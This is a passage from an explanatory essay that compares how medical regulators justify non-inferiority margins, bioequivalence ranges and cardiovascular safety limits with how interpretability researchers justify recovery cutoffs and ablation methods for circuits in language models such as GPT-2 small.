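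FDA kept M2 in the final version. It argued that the ethical objection to placebo also applies to a drug that loses most of an effective treatment's benefit, so approving such a drug would usually be unacceptable. To show that this wasn't a new legal standard, FDA quoted a policy that President Clinton and Vice President Gore announced in 1995. Under that policy, a new therapy must be as effective as approved alternatives if the disease is life-threatening, can cause irreversible harm, or is contagious with serious consequences for others.

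The 1995 policy partly addresses EFSPI's complaint about trial design, because the policy depends on the disease. Where an existing drug saves lives, a placebo trial is normally ruled out, so the diseases that call for M2 are largely the ones that call for a non-inferiority trial. EFSPI's demand for consistency could also be met by applying M2 more widely, so it doesn't by itself support abolishing M2.

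*Transitioning to active-controlled trials to evaluate cardiovascular safety and efficacy of medications* points out that a new drug could satisfy the M1 of 1.9 from the ximelagatran trial even if its observed risk were well above warfarin's. If M1 were the only limit, for instance, a drug with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 1.8 would pass, though its risk might be 80% higher than warfarin's.

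FDA's argument establishes that there should be a limit below M1 when lives are at stake, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 50% and 75%. EFSPI was right that this choice is subjective. The choice of a 70% recovery cutoff is subjective in the same way. It is easy to show that a circuit must do more than beat the corrupted run, but that rules out little of the range from 0% to 100%.

### Antibiotic margins

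Regulators once used a formula for antibiotic trials that left little to judgment. In 1992, FDA's division for anti-infective drugs published margins that depended on the cure rate of the better drug in the trial. The table gives these margins and the approximate number of patients each group would need for an 80% chance of passing if both drugs cure 90%, 80% or 70% of patients.

| Cure rate of the better drug | Margin | Patients per group | Patients per group with a 10-point margin |
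|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 10 points | 140 | 140 |
| 80–89% | 15 points | 110 | 250 |
| 70–79% | 20 points | 80 | 330 |

Most companies that submitted comparative trials of anti-infective drugs to FDA in the following years used this "step function". The steps kept trials small, whether or not FDA intended that. A measured cure rate near 70% varies more by chance than one near 90%, so a fixed margin would have required more than twice as many patients at the lower rate. The formula did not account for how many patients would recover without treatment.

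One objection was that the margin jumped between steps. If the better drug cured 80% of patients, the margin was 15 points, but if it cured 79%, the margin was 20. Companies faced an easier test when the drugs did worse. The statistician Röhmel showed in 2001 that letting the observed results set the margin seriously increased the chance of passing an inferior drug.

European regulators had already proposed a different rule in 1997, with a margin of 10 points at every cure rate and possibly less above 90%. They were apparently concerned about the failure rate. If the standard drug cures 90% of patients, a drug that is 10 points worse fails twice as often, in 20% of patients instead of 10%.

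A fixed 10-point margin still doesn't account for patients who recover without treatment. Suppose that 65% of patients with some mild infection recover without treatment and 75% recover on the standard drug. The 1992 formula would set the margin at 20 points, twice the drug's effect, so a sugar pill would pass a large enough trial. Even the 10-point European margin would equal the drug's whole effect.

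FDA withdrew the step function in February 2001 and told companies to justify each margin. The following year, its advisers agreed that infections differ too much for a common statistical rule. They also discussed "biocreep", in which each new antibiotic is slightly worse than the last and then becomes the comparison drug for the next. Debate over which infections suited non-inferiority trials continued for years, and FDA's *Antibacterial Drug Products* (2010) responded to it. FDA considered historical data unlikely to support any margin for sinusitis, flare-ups of chronic bronchitis or middle-ear infections.

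In its 2016 guidance, which replaced the 2010 document, FDA describes margins of 10 to 15 points as common for antibiotics. These margins are close to those of 1992, but FDA now justifies them by the large difference in outcomes between treated and untreated patients. Where there is no placebo trial, it accepts historical records if they give good estimates of outcomes with and without treatment, the patients are comparable, and the difference is large. For example, cure rates of 10–20% without the drug and 70–80% with it can support a margin, but rates of 40% and 55% can't support a 15-point margin because a change in how doctors defined the disease could easily produce that difference.

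Pneumonia meets these conditions. FDA uses three reports on patients whom doctors treated, or left without specific treatment, between 1929 and 1962:

| Report | Deaths, untreated | Deaths, treated | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 1943 | 41% | 17% | 24 (21 to 27) |
| Dowling and Lepper, 1951, sulfonamides | 30.5% | 12.3% | 18.2 (15 to 21) |
| Dowling and Lepper, 1951, penicillins and tetracyclines | 30.5% | 5.1% | 25.4 (22 to 28) |
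| Austrian and Gold, 1964 | 82% | 17% | 65 (41 to 79) |

Even the lowest confidence limit, 15 points, is above the 10-point margin that FDA considers valid for deaths from pneumonia, so a drug that passes should be better than no treatment. FDA acknowledges that the evidence is old and observational, and that general medical care has improved since. The 82% comes from only 17 patients. But the differences are large enough that moderate errors wouldn't change the conclusion for patients this ill.

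The historical records are much less useful for deciding whether 10 points is an acceptable loss. If 5% of patients die on the standard antibiotic, a new drug could meet the margin with a death rate approaching 15%. If the standard drug's effect is 15 points, the lowest estimate, the margin guarantees that a new drug keeps only a third of it, which is less than FDA asks of heart drugs. FDA defends its choice of acceptable loss as clinical judgment. The evidence supports M1 for antibiotics where the disease is severe, but M2 remains a convention.

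### The 80–125% range for generic drugs

A company that copies an existing pill normally doesn't have to show again that the drug works. It gives the copy and the original to volunteers and measures how much of the drug enters the blood and how high the concentration rises. For each measurement, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of copy to original must lie between 80% and 125%. Regulators call a copy that meets this standard bioequivalent.

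The 80–125% range starts from a medical judgment that a 20% difference in the amount of drug in the blood rarely matters. Its limits are equally far from 100% on a logarithmic scale because they are reciprocals. If the copy delivers 80% as much drug as the original, the original delivers 1 / 0.8 = 125% as much as the copy. Swapping the two products therefore can't change the verdict, as it could with a range of 80–120%.

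The limits apply to the whole confidence interval, so the measured ratio has to be well inside them. They are often misread as allowing a generic to contain 20% less of the drug or 25% more. A copy with a ratio of 92% and an interval from 85% to 99% passes, but one with a ratio of 85% and an interval from 78% to 92% fails, even though 85% is within the range.

A 20% difference matters a great deal for some drugs. With warfarin, slightly too much can cause bleeding and slightly too little can allow a clot. Regulators therefore narrow the range for drugs whose effective and harmful doses are close together, typically to 90–111%, which is symmetrical in the same way (1 / 0.9 = 1.11). This ties the tolerance to the consequences of an error. A 20% difference is harmless for a drug whose effect barely changes when the dose doubles, but it could injure someone taking a drug with a steep response.

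Symmetry explains why 125% goes with 80%, but the 80% still depends on medical judgment. Similarly, if researchers wanted a two-sided limit on a circuit's recovery and treated recovery as a ratio, a floor of 70% would imply a ceiling of 1 / 0.7, or about 143%, but that wouldn't help justify the 70%.

### Two limits for diabetes drugs

FDA's limits for diabetes drugs concern harm. Companies had long won approval by showing that a drug lowered blood sugar, but heart disease and strokes are the leading causes of illness and death among people with diabetes, and a drug could make these more likely. In a background document for its advisers, FDA (2018) lists the findings that had raised concern:

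- In a trial published in 1970, patients on tolbutamide and a diet died of cardiovascular causes about two and a half times as often as patients on the diet alone.
- In pooled trials of muraglitazar, 1.47% of patients died or had a heart attack or stroke, against 0.67% of the comparison group.
- A pooled analysis of 42 trials suggested that rosiglitazone raised the risk of a heart attack by 43%.
- In a trial of intensive blood-sugar control, 257 patients died, compared with 203 on standard treatment.

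In July 2008, FDA asked its advisers how much excess cardiovascular risk from a new drug a company should have to rule out. Most thought that an upper confidence limit somewhere between 1.2 and 1.4 would be reasonable for the hazard ratio, which compares the rate of cardiovascular events on the drug with the rate in the comparison group. Later that year, FDA issued guidance with two limits. Before approval, a company had to show that the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval was below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company would generally have to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. FDA added that a best estimate of 1.5 wouldn't be reassuring even with an upper limit below 1.8.

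The 1.3 is the middle of the range that the advisers favoured, but 1.8 is far outside it, and the guidance gives no calculation for either number. Feasibility offers a likely explanation. The precision of a hazard ratio depends mainly on how many events occur. With two equal groups and a drug that has no effect on risk, a trial has a 90% chance of meeting the limit if it records this many events:

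events = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln limit)²

| Upper limit to rule out | Events needed |
|---|---|
| 1.8 | 122 |
| 1.4 | 372 |
| 1.3 | 611 |
| 1.2 | 1,265 |

The company testing semaglutide designed the SUSTAIN-6 trial to rule out 1.8 before approval, and planned to continue until at least 122 events had occurred. In earlier development programmes, FDA had counted only 40 events for saxagliptin, 38 for liraglutide and 18 for alogliptin, and even 40 events would typically leave an upper confidence limit of about 1.9 for a harmless drug. Ruling out 1.8 thus required several times as many events as before, but only a fifth as many as ruling out 1.3 would have. This allowed FDA to approve drugs while the larger trials continued. The 1.8 limit doesn't mean that an 80% increase in heart attacks and strokes would have been tolerable.

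The limit of 1.3 isn't negligible either. In the large saxagliptin trial, 1,222 of 16,492 patients had a cardiovascular event over roughly two years, or about 3.5 per 100 patients a year. A 30% increase would add about one event per 100 patients each year. The same ratio would add fewer events among younger and healthier patients.

By 2018, companies had completed eight trials under the guidance. None showed excess cardiovascular risk, and some drugs reduced it. FDA then asked its advisers to assess the value of each limit and to say whether every new diabetes drug still needed such a trial or only those with some prior sign of danger. RAPS's *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs* describes the draft guidance that followed, which covered safety risks beyond cardiovascular ones.

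In the trials, patients on saxagliptin were hospitalised for heart failure more often, and patients on canagliflozin had more amputations. The combined count of cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes included neither, so a drug could pass comfortably at 1.3 and still have a serious side effect.

The eight reassuring results are good evidence about those drugs but weaker evidence that the requirement was unnecessary, since companies may have dropped riskier drugs before paying for a large trial. They also don't help justify the limit of 1.3, because they would have been just as reassuring if FDA had chosen 1.25 or 1.35. EMA issued its own requirements for the cardiovascular safety of diabetes drugs in 2012 without specifying a numerical limit in advance.

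### What turned a convention into a justified limit

Of the four, antibiotic margins gained the most support, because doctors had recorded what happened to pneumonia patients before effective drugs were available. The FDA could use those records to check whether the customary margin was smaller than the effect it was meant to protect. Sinusitis had no usable record, so the same check removed the basis for a margin. Regulators improved the range for generic drugs in a different way, by adjusting it for medicines where errors are unusually harmful. Both changes required information from outside the comparison to which the limit was applied.

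Nothing similar has happened for the 50% rule. More trials that use it can show which drugs pass, but not how much benefit patients would give up. FDA likewise learned a great deal about drugs from the diabetes trials, but little about its limits. Similarly, finding more circuits that score above 70% won't justify a 70% cutoff. The counterpart of the untreated pneumonia patients would be a set of explanations known to be wrong, which researchers can construct without harming anyone.

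## How often margins go unjustified, and what that costs

Even where outside evidence could justify a margin, readers often can't tell whether researchers used it. Researchers nearly always publish the margin, but about half of them give no reason for it. An unexplained margin may still be sound, because the reason may be in a document that the article doesn't mention, and experts may consider even a fully explained margin too wide. Neither a missing reason nor a wide margin shows whether a worse treatment has passed, which depends on the trial results. Most available counts cover only missing reasons.

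### Missing reasons

Rehal, Morris and colleagues (2016), in *Non-inferiority trials*, reviewed 168 articles that leading medical journals published between January 2010 and May 2015. Of these articles, 98% included the margin, but only 45% justified it, and 54% made no attempt to justify it.

The 45% figure reflects a lenient standard. Rehal and colleagues counted any attempt at justification, including statements that the margin was "deemed appropriate". *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations for the Design and Interpretation of Noninferiority Trials* (Aberegg, Hersh and Samore, 2017) applied a stricter test to 163 trials from five leading journals. The trial reports gave no reason for 58% of the margins and a vague one for 17%. They explained the other 25% clearly enough for a reader to reproduce the margin. The two reviews cover many of the same journals and years, so their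 agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the samples were independent.

Many of the published reasons for a margin are unrelated to how well the established drug works. Althunian, de Boer and colleagues examined 273 drug trials in *Methods of defining the non-inferiority margin in randomized, double-blind controlled trials* (2017) and found an explanation of the margin for 115. Of these, 47 used past evidence on the established drug, 42 relied on expert opinion and 9 copied the margin from similar trials. Five used earlier trials of the new drug, which can't show how much of the established drug's benefit patients would lose. Only 13 used the fixed-margin method that the FDA recommends.

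*A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* (Totton, Julious and colleagues, 2024) searched protocols and registry entries as well as articles. Of 114 trials, 54% justified the margin, 21% didn't, and 25% had too few documents available to tell. Excluding the unclear cases, 72% justified it.

Researchers justified 49 of the 62 margins by arguing that a smaller difference wouldn't matter clinically. They had consulted clinicians for 30 of them and patients for 20. Only 10 of the 62 were justified by showing that the new treatment would beat placebo. In FDA's terms, most of these researchers had defended M2 without establishing M1. Some may have had no choice, since placebo data may not exist for a comparison of two operations. Three other margins were justified by the difference the trial could detect, but EMA rejects margins chosen because they are achievable.

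### What protocols and registries add

Trial protocols often justify margins that the published articles don't. The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes protocols alongside its articles, and Rehal and colleagues checked them for the 61 trials in their sample from that journal. The articles alone justified 31% of the margins, and adding the protocols raised this to 64%, so the protocols supplied nearly half of the missing reasons. Fourteen of these trials based the margin on preserving part of the established treatment's effect, one more than the researchers had found in all 168 articles.

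Registering a margin in advance could show that researchers chose it before they saw the results, but few researchers do this. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Reinaud, Mavoungou and colleagues, 2025) examined trials on the main US registry. Of 266 trials completed between 2010 and 2015, only 3.0% had a margin on record at registration. In another 7.5%, researchers first entered the margin after collecting all the data on the main outcome. Among 327 trials registered in 2022 and early 2023, 9.2% had a margin at registration, and only six included a justification for it.

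A late entry doesn't prove that anyone changed the margin. In the five older trials that gave a margin both at registration and in the article, the two margins matched. But Reinaud and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 9% of margins differed between the protocol sent to an ethics committee and the published article. Without an early public record, readers can't rule out such a change.

### Whether reporting has improved

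The best evidence of improvement comes from *Non-Inferiority Trials* (Sengul, Escobar and colleagues, 2024), which applied the same method to 823 trials published in 2014 and 2019. The share with a justified margin rose from 37% to 57%, and reasons based on what patients value went from almost none to 21%. Sengul and colleagues also read protocols, so some of the increase may only reflect that more protocols were available by 2019.

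Researchers made much less progress on reporting how much of the established treatment's effect the margin would preserve. Only 3% of the 2014 trials and 5% of the 2019 trials reported this, a difference that could be due to chance.

| Review | Trials | Gave a reason for the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Althunian and colleagues | 273 double-blind drug trials, 2000–2015 | 42% |
| Rehal and colleagues | 168 articles in leading journals, 2010–2015 | 45% |
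| Reinaud and colleagues | 208 articles on trials completed 2010–2015 | 41% |
| Aberegg and colleagues | 163 trials in five leading journals, 2011–2016 | 42% |
| Sengul and colleagues | 316 trials published in 2014 | 37% |
| Sengul and colleagues | 507 trials published in 2019 | 57% |
| Totton and colleagues | 114 UK publicly funded trials | 54% |

Althunian and colleagues found no improvement between 2000 and 2015, even though a CONSORT extension for reporting these trials came out in 2006. Only two of the 118 journals they checked explicitly told authors to follow it. FDA's 2010 draft guidance may have had more influence, since use of the fixed-margin method rose from 2.5% to 8.2% of trials after the guidance appeared.

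### Margins that experts criticised

The nearest thing to a count of criticised margins comes from confidential letters in which EMA advised companies planning trials. *Regulatory Scientific Advice on Non-Inferiority Drug Trials* (Wangge, Putzeist and colleagues, 2013) analysed 156 letters from 2008 and 2009, which contained 86 responses about margins. EMA objected in just over half of these responses, recommending a stricter margin in 35 and questioning the justification in 9. It supported the company's proposal in the other 42.

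That doesn't mean EMA would object to half of all margins, because companies that ask for advice may be the ones with difficult cases. Some will also have tightened their margins afterwards, though they weren't required to.

Other critics have compared margins with the differences that researchers usually consider worth finding. In the non-inferiority trials reviewed by Totton and colleagues, the median margin for outcomes on a continuous scale, such as a symptom score, was 0.35 standard deviations. The loss that a typical margin allowed was therefore as large as the benefit that superiority trials funded by a major UK public programme were typically designed to detect. For outcomes measured as percentages, the margins were smaller than the target benefits, at 8 percentage points compared with 20.

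*Non-inferiority designs in clinical trials for antithrombotic therapy in TAVR patients* criticises the margins in trials of anti-clotting treatment after heart-valve replacement. It estimates that, if the treatments were adopted, these margins could allow 800 to 3,500 more bad outcomes among the roughly 73,000 US patients who have the procedure each year, though no such harm has been observed.

Researchers studying similar treatments choose different margins. According to *Methodological standards in non-inferiority AIDS trials*, most of 18 HIV trials used margins between 10% and 15%, and only four justified their choice.

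Two diabetes trials in the data of Aberegg and colleagues show how much this can matter. Both measured HbA1c, an indicator of long-term blood sugar, and in both the new drug lowered it slightly less than the established one:

| New drug | Established drug | Shortfall in percentage points (95% interval) | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exenatide | Liraglutide | 0.21 (0.08 to 0.33) | 0.25 | Failed |
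| Linagliptin | Glimepiride | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.30) | 0.35 | Passed |

The shortfalls were almost identical, so the verdicts depended on the margins. If the two trials had swapped margins, exenatide would have passed and linagliptin would have failed. There may have been good reasons for the different margins, since the established drugs weren't the same.

### Margins that stopped fitting the trial

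A margin can also become too loose after researchers have chosen it. Greco, Spagnolo and colleagues (2024) studied 48 comparisons with margins in percentage points in *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials*. In a trial of the Portico heart valve, researchers expected 25% of patients given existing valves to have a bad outcome. They set the margin at 8 points, which allowed a rate of 33% with the Portico, or 1.32 times the expected rate.

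Only 13.4% of the comparison group had a bad outcome. Keeping the ratio of 1.32 would have shrunk the margin to 4.3 points. The new valve's upper confidence limit was 6.5 points, so it passed the original margin but would have failed the adjusted one.

Greco and colleagues made the same adjustment throughout. Ten of the 42 comparisons that had originally shown non-inferiority no longer did, and one that had originally failed now passed. None of the 10 articles warned about this in its conclusions.

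The adjustment doesn't prove that the 10 treatments were worse. A researcher might have had a good reason to fix the margin in points, in which case a lower event rate wouldn't change it. But if the researcher chose the margin because patients could tolerate a 32% increase in risk, the original margin no longer matched that increase. Readers can't tell which applies unless the researchers explain their choice.

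### Whether worse treatments have passed

Few treatments have passed a non-inferiority test despite being demonstrably worse. The new treatment was significantly worse than the established one in 22 of the 182 comparisons that Aberegg and colleagues analysed, and in 19 of those 22 it failed to show non-inferiority. The three that passed were an anaemia drug for people with kidney failure, targeted radiotherapy for breast cancer, and linagliptin. In the radiotherapy trial, cancer returned in the breast 0.7 percentage points more often, with an interval from 0.04 to 1.4 and a margin of 2.5. Whether passing it was a mistake depends on whether that loss was acceptable, which can't be determined statistically.

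This count misses treatments that were slightly worse in trials too small to detect the difference. Pooling many trials makes it possible to detect such differences. *Efficacy of experimental treatments compared with standard treatments in non-inferiority trials* (Soonawala, Middelburg and colleagues, 2010) combined 175 comparisons from 170 trials. If researchers had regularly used loose margins to pass weaker treatments, the pooled result would have favoured the established ones.

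The average relative risk was 0.994 (interval 0.978 to 1.010), where a figure above 1 would favour the established treatment. The median margin allowed a relative risk of 1.31, so on average the new treatments showed almost none of the loss that the margins permitted. Industry-funded trials looked no worse than publicly funded ones.

Unpublished failures could have made the new treatments look better than they were. However, Gladstone and Vach's *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment* (2014) reports that their earlier study of registered trials, which are less prone to this bias, also found an average difference close to zero.

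An unjustified margin doesn't seem to be a sign of a weaker result either. Rehal and colleagues found that 62% of the 29 worst-reported trials claimed non-inferiority, compared with 79% of all 168, although they had expected badly reported trials to claim it more often. *Including non-inferiority trials in meta-analyses of chronic medical conditions* covers 38 non-inferiority trials, of which 34 didn't justify the margin. Their reported effects didn't differ significantly from those of superiority trials in the same analyses.

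These averages are reassuring about medicine as a whole, but a particular drug could still be an exception. They also compare new treatments only with established ones, so they can't show that either kind works better than placebo.

### Why loose margins have done little damage

The quality of the treatments that enter trials may explain these results better than the margins do. Gladstone and Vach simulated 174 real trials, keeping each one's sample size and margin. For each trial they generated 10,000 imaginary versions, drawing the new treatment's true effect at random, and counted how many of the treatments that passed were truly worse than the established one. They repeated this under three assumptions about the treatments being tested:

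| Treatments tested that were truly worse | Treatments passed that were truly worse, on average |
|---|---|
| 50% | 36% |
| 69% | 52% |
| 84% | 68% |

The margins filtered out some worse treatments, but the chance that a passed treatment was worse depended heavily on how many worse ones there were at the start. Gladstone and Vach focus on the middle case, in which a treatment passed by the typical trial had a 56% chance of being truly worse. They concede that the 50% assumption may be more realistic today, because the average difference in real trials is close to zero. "Worse" also includes losses too small for any patient to notice.

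They nevertheless propose a third limit, M3, alongside M1 and M2. It would be narrow enough that, even if 69% of the treatments tested were worse, fewer than half of those that passed would be worse. For continuous outcomes, M3 would be about 0.2 standard deviations, half the typical margin they found.

The same arithmetic would apply to a recovery cutoff for circuits, but there is less reason to trust a candidate circuit than a candidate drug. A new drug has usually gone through years of successful testing before it reaches a non-inferiority trial. A circuit often comes from a search for the highest-scoring components, which can produce high scores even when the explanation is wrong. Medicine's good record with loose margins therefore only weakly supports a loose cutoff in interpretability.

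### Biocreep

Small losses could also add up from one generation of drugs to the next, an effect called biocreep that FDA's advisers on antibiotics discussed. If three successive drugs each kept half of the previous one's benefit, the third would have an eighth of the original benefit.

A decline that steep is very unlikely to get through properly run trials. A drug whose true loss equals the margin has only a 2.5% chance of passing, so the chance of three in a row is about 1 in 64,000. A series of smaller losses is more plausible. If a trial has a 90% chance of passing an equally good drug, it has about a 37% chance of passing one that loses half the margin. Three such drugs in a row would all pass about 5% of the time, for a total loss of one and a half times the margin.

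Badly run trials raise the chance of wrongly declaring a treatment non-inferior. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, that chance can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

*Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* warns of biocreep in coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, where manufacturers test each generation only against the one before. Biocreep is the gradual loss of efficacy that can build up when each new device is allowed to be slightly worse than the last. Some of these stent trials would have accepted a new device that raised the risk of a bad outcome by more than 50%.

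The same review describes a related failure with stents designed to dissolve in the body. Their expected advantages included fewer late blood clots and a shorter course of anti-clotting drugs. Several trials found them non-inferior on early complications, but the expected advantages did not appear, or the devices did worse than conventional stents. Patients therefore got no benefit in return for any loss of effectiveness that the margins allowed.

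The pooled trials don't show new treatments tending to do slightly worse than established ones, as they would if biocreep were common. Those averages could still hide a decline in one field, because they don't track successive generations of treatments. *A victim of its own progress*, on migraine prevention drugs, recommends basing margins partly on the established drug's original placebo-controlled trials, so that each new drug has a fixed reference point.

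If interpretability researchers simplified a circuit in stages and compared each version only with the last, they could miss how much of the original effect they had lost. Three stages that each kept 70% of the previous version's effect would leave about 34% of the original. They can avoid this with little extra work by comparing every version with the full model.

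## Fixing the claim and the measurement before the number

Comparing every version of a circuit with the full model only helps if the researcher measures recovery the same way each time. Statisticians call the quantity a study aims to estimate its estimand. In a drug trial, the estimand includes who the patients are, which treatments they receive and which outcome the researchers count. A cutoff for circuits needs the same detail, because two reasonable ways of measuring recovery can put the same circuit on opposite sides of a 70% cutoff.

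### The choices behind a score

Researchers often call a model's components nodes and the connections between them edges. Anyone who measures recovery makes at least seven choices, shown here for the sentences about Mary and John:

| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Prefer "Mary" to "John", or prefer "Mary" to every other word |
| Prompts | Mention the right name first, mention it second, or mix the two |
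| Corruption | Swap the two names, or use three unrelated names |
| Ablation | Replace activations with zero, with a mean, or with values from another input |
| Unit | Ablate whole nodes, or only individual edges |
| Metric | Logit difference, probability, or share of correct answers |
| Averaging | Divide the average restored effect by the average gap, or calculate recovery for each sentence and average the results |

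The averaging method can decide whether a circuit passes. Suppose the clean and corrupted runs differ by 4.0 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit restores 2.0 and 1.0, respectively. Dividing the averages is equivalent to dividing the totals, 3.0 / 4.5, and gives 67%, so the circuit fails a 70% cutoff. Calculating recovery for each sentence gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%, so it passes. Wang and colleagues divided averages to get their 87%, while *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) averages the recovery of individual examples.

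The corrupted sentence determines what the circuit has to explain. If the researcher replaces a name with a random one, the circuit only has to account for the model's preference for the right name over a random name. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that this is a different task from producing the right name.

### Known circuits under different tests

*Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) is an early demonstration of the problem. The researchers compared the ablation methods of seven earlier studies, found that no two were the same, and then retested some of the published circuits with other methods.

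Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges at particular word positions, but they tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, at the positions the circuit specified, the median score was well over 100%. That test is closer to the original hypothesis than the one that produced the 87%. Smaller changes also moved the score:

- Replacing activations with values from another sentence, instead of a mean, lowered it.
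- Ablating at every word position, instead of only the specified ones, lowered it.
- Sentences that mentioned the wrong name first scored higher than those that mentioned the right name first.
- Calculating the mean activation from more sentences raised it.
- Averaging the recovery of individual sentences raised it.

Scores for individual sentences varied enormously, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matched the model on average but not on many sentences.

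The docstring circuit had a similar problem. A docstring is the text in a Python function that describes it, and the circuit predicts which of the function's inputs the text will describe next. Its discoverers also specified edges and word positions but tested nodes at all positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated only at the specified positions, the score fell, which suggests that important computation happens elsewhere. Edge ablation gave a much higher score with mean values than with values from another input, so the discoverers' trust in their circuit might have depended on which they used.

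For a third circuit, which recalls what sport a famous athlete plays, the baseline accuracy depends on the replacement value used in the ablation. Replacing every activation in the model with a mean left the model guessing among three sports, so it was right about 33% of the time. Replacing them with activations from an athlete in another sport pushed the model towards that sport, so it was right 0% of the time.

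No standard correction converts one method's score into another's. Mean ablation raised the score of the docstring circuit, but *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found the opposite with larger models. Its docstring circuits were selected using values from corrupted prompts, and under mean ablation two of them scored 0% while a third still scored 92%. The effect of choosing nodes or edges is just as unpredictable. Edge ablation raised the score of Wang and colleagues' circuit, but the stricter edge test lowered scores in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which studied circuits that copy sequences of words. Its looser test preserved every outgoing edge of any node with at least one edge in the circuit. This inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because edges outside the circuit contributed much of the measured accuracy.

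Even complete knowledge of a model doesn't settle which ablation to use. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny model compiled from a known program that calculates the proportion of x's among the letters so far. One of its edges carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every input. Replacing that edge's activation with its value from another input changes nothing, which implies that the edge isn't part of the circuit, but replacing it with zero destroys the position information, which implies that it is.

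The right method depends on the claim. Miller and colleagues advise researchers to test edges if the circuit consists of edges, and to test particular positions if the circuit specifies them. For the sentences about Mary and John, they suggest zero ablation if the circuit is meant to include the mechanism that decides a name should come next. Mean ablation is appropriate if the claim is only about which name the model chooses when it is about to produce one. A researcher who made these decisions after seeing the scores could pick whichever method cleared the cutoff.

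### How often defensible methods disagree

The studies above mostly change one or two choices at a time and look at the score. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) changed seven together and checked whether the explanation itself stayed the same. Its motive was the EU's documentation rules for high-risk AI systems, under which two competent analysts ought to file compatible accounts of the same system.

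Mahale used GPT-2 small and the task from Wang and colleagues' paper. Each specification was a complete set of choices: the method for finding the circuit, the ablation, the corruption, the metric, the threshold, the prompt wording and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale set the plan before running the main experiment. The plan had 18,480 specifications, but one of the seven methods for finding circuits crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a short claim.

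A claim stated whether the circuit was mainly in the model's early, middle or late layers, which are the successive stages of its computation. It also stated whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed, according to its size. That allowed nine possible claims, all of which occurred. The main result is the share of pairs of specifications that led to different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

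N is the total number of specifications, n is the number that produced a particular claim, and the sum runs over all nine claims. F is 0% if every specification produces the same claim and about 89% if all nine claims are equally common.

| What the two specifications had in common | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 73.2% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
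| Corruption | 70.9% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Search method | 70.2% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size also removed from the claim | 27.1% |

Some of the disagreements were contradictions. The most common claim, from 41.1% of specifications, was that the behaviour comes from a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that it comes from a sparse circuit in the late layers. Standardising the metric reduced disagreement the most, but analysts still disagreed more often than not.

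The 59.4% mostly reflects one metric, comprehensiveness, which tests necessity by measuring how much the model's performance drops when the circuit is removed. Almost every specification that used comprehensiveness produced a circuit, while 78% of those that used sufficiency didn't, so comprehensiveness accounts for more than three-quarters of the pairs behind the 59.4%. Analysts who all measured sufficiency, as a recovery cutoff requires, might disagree more or less often.

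The 27.1% also combines very different cases. At each circuit size from 10 to 2,000 edges, claims differed in 34% to 58% of pairs. (These figures come from claims that still mention size, which raises the overall rate only from 27.1% to 27.5%.) Among circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, all the claims were identical. A third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits were right on about 51% of sentences, roughly the same as guessing between two names. A recovery cutoff would probably have rejected many of them. The study is therefore good evidence that defensible methods can produce contradictory explanations, but it doesn't show how often explanations would conflict if every circuit first had to pass a demanding sufficiency test.

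The disagreements might also be harmless. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that circuits with different edges often performed the same computation, so analysts who name different edges might all be right. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same sentences right. They agreed on 60% of sentences, almost exactly what chance would produce given each circuit's accuracy. Circuits that answered at random would also give this result, so it proves little for the smallest ones. But agreement was also close to chance at larger sizes, where accuracy rose as high as 95%, which suggests that the circuits weren't interchangeable.

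The search methods did find something real. At the same circuit size, claims from discovered circuits differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for circuits made of random edges.

### A rule based on agreement

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when a claim is stable enough to file with a regulator. The analyst first lists every defensible specification and runs them all. If π* is the share of specifications that give the commonest claim, and α is the tolerance for disagreement, then the claim is "filable" when

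π* ≥ 1 − α

Mahale tried tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, so the most common claim needed a share of at least 95%, 90% or 80%, but its share was 41.1%. Vaguer claims had higher shares but still failed. The vaguest had only two versions, and the more common one reached 72.9%.

This rule spares the regulator from deciding which method is correct, but it measures agreement rather than accuracy. In Mahale's study, random circuits with 1,000 or more edges all led to the same claim because they touch every component of GPT-2 small. A random circuit of that size would therefore satisfy the rule at any tolerance.

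The result also depends on how the analyst turns circuits into claims. Mahale designed the nine categories, and a scheme with a single category would always give 100% agreement. To reduce this risk, Mahale fixed the scheme in advance and tried other boundaries between the size classes. The overall disagreement stayed between 70% and 77%. The bigger limitation is that the study covers one small model and one task. Mahale planned to repeat the study on another model, Pythia-160m, but hadn't done so when the paper came out.

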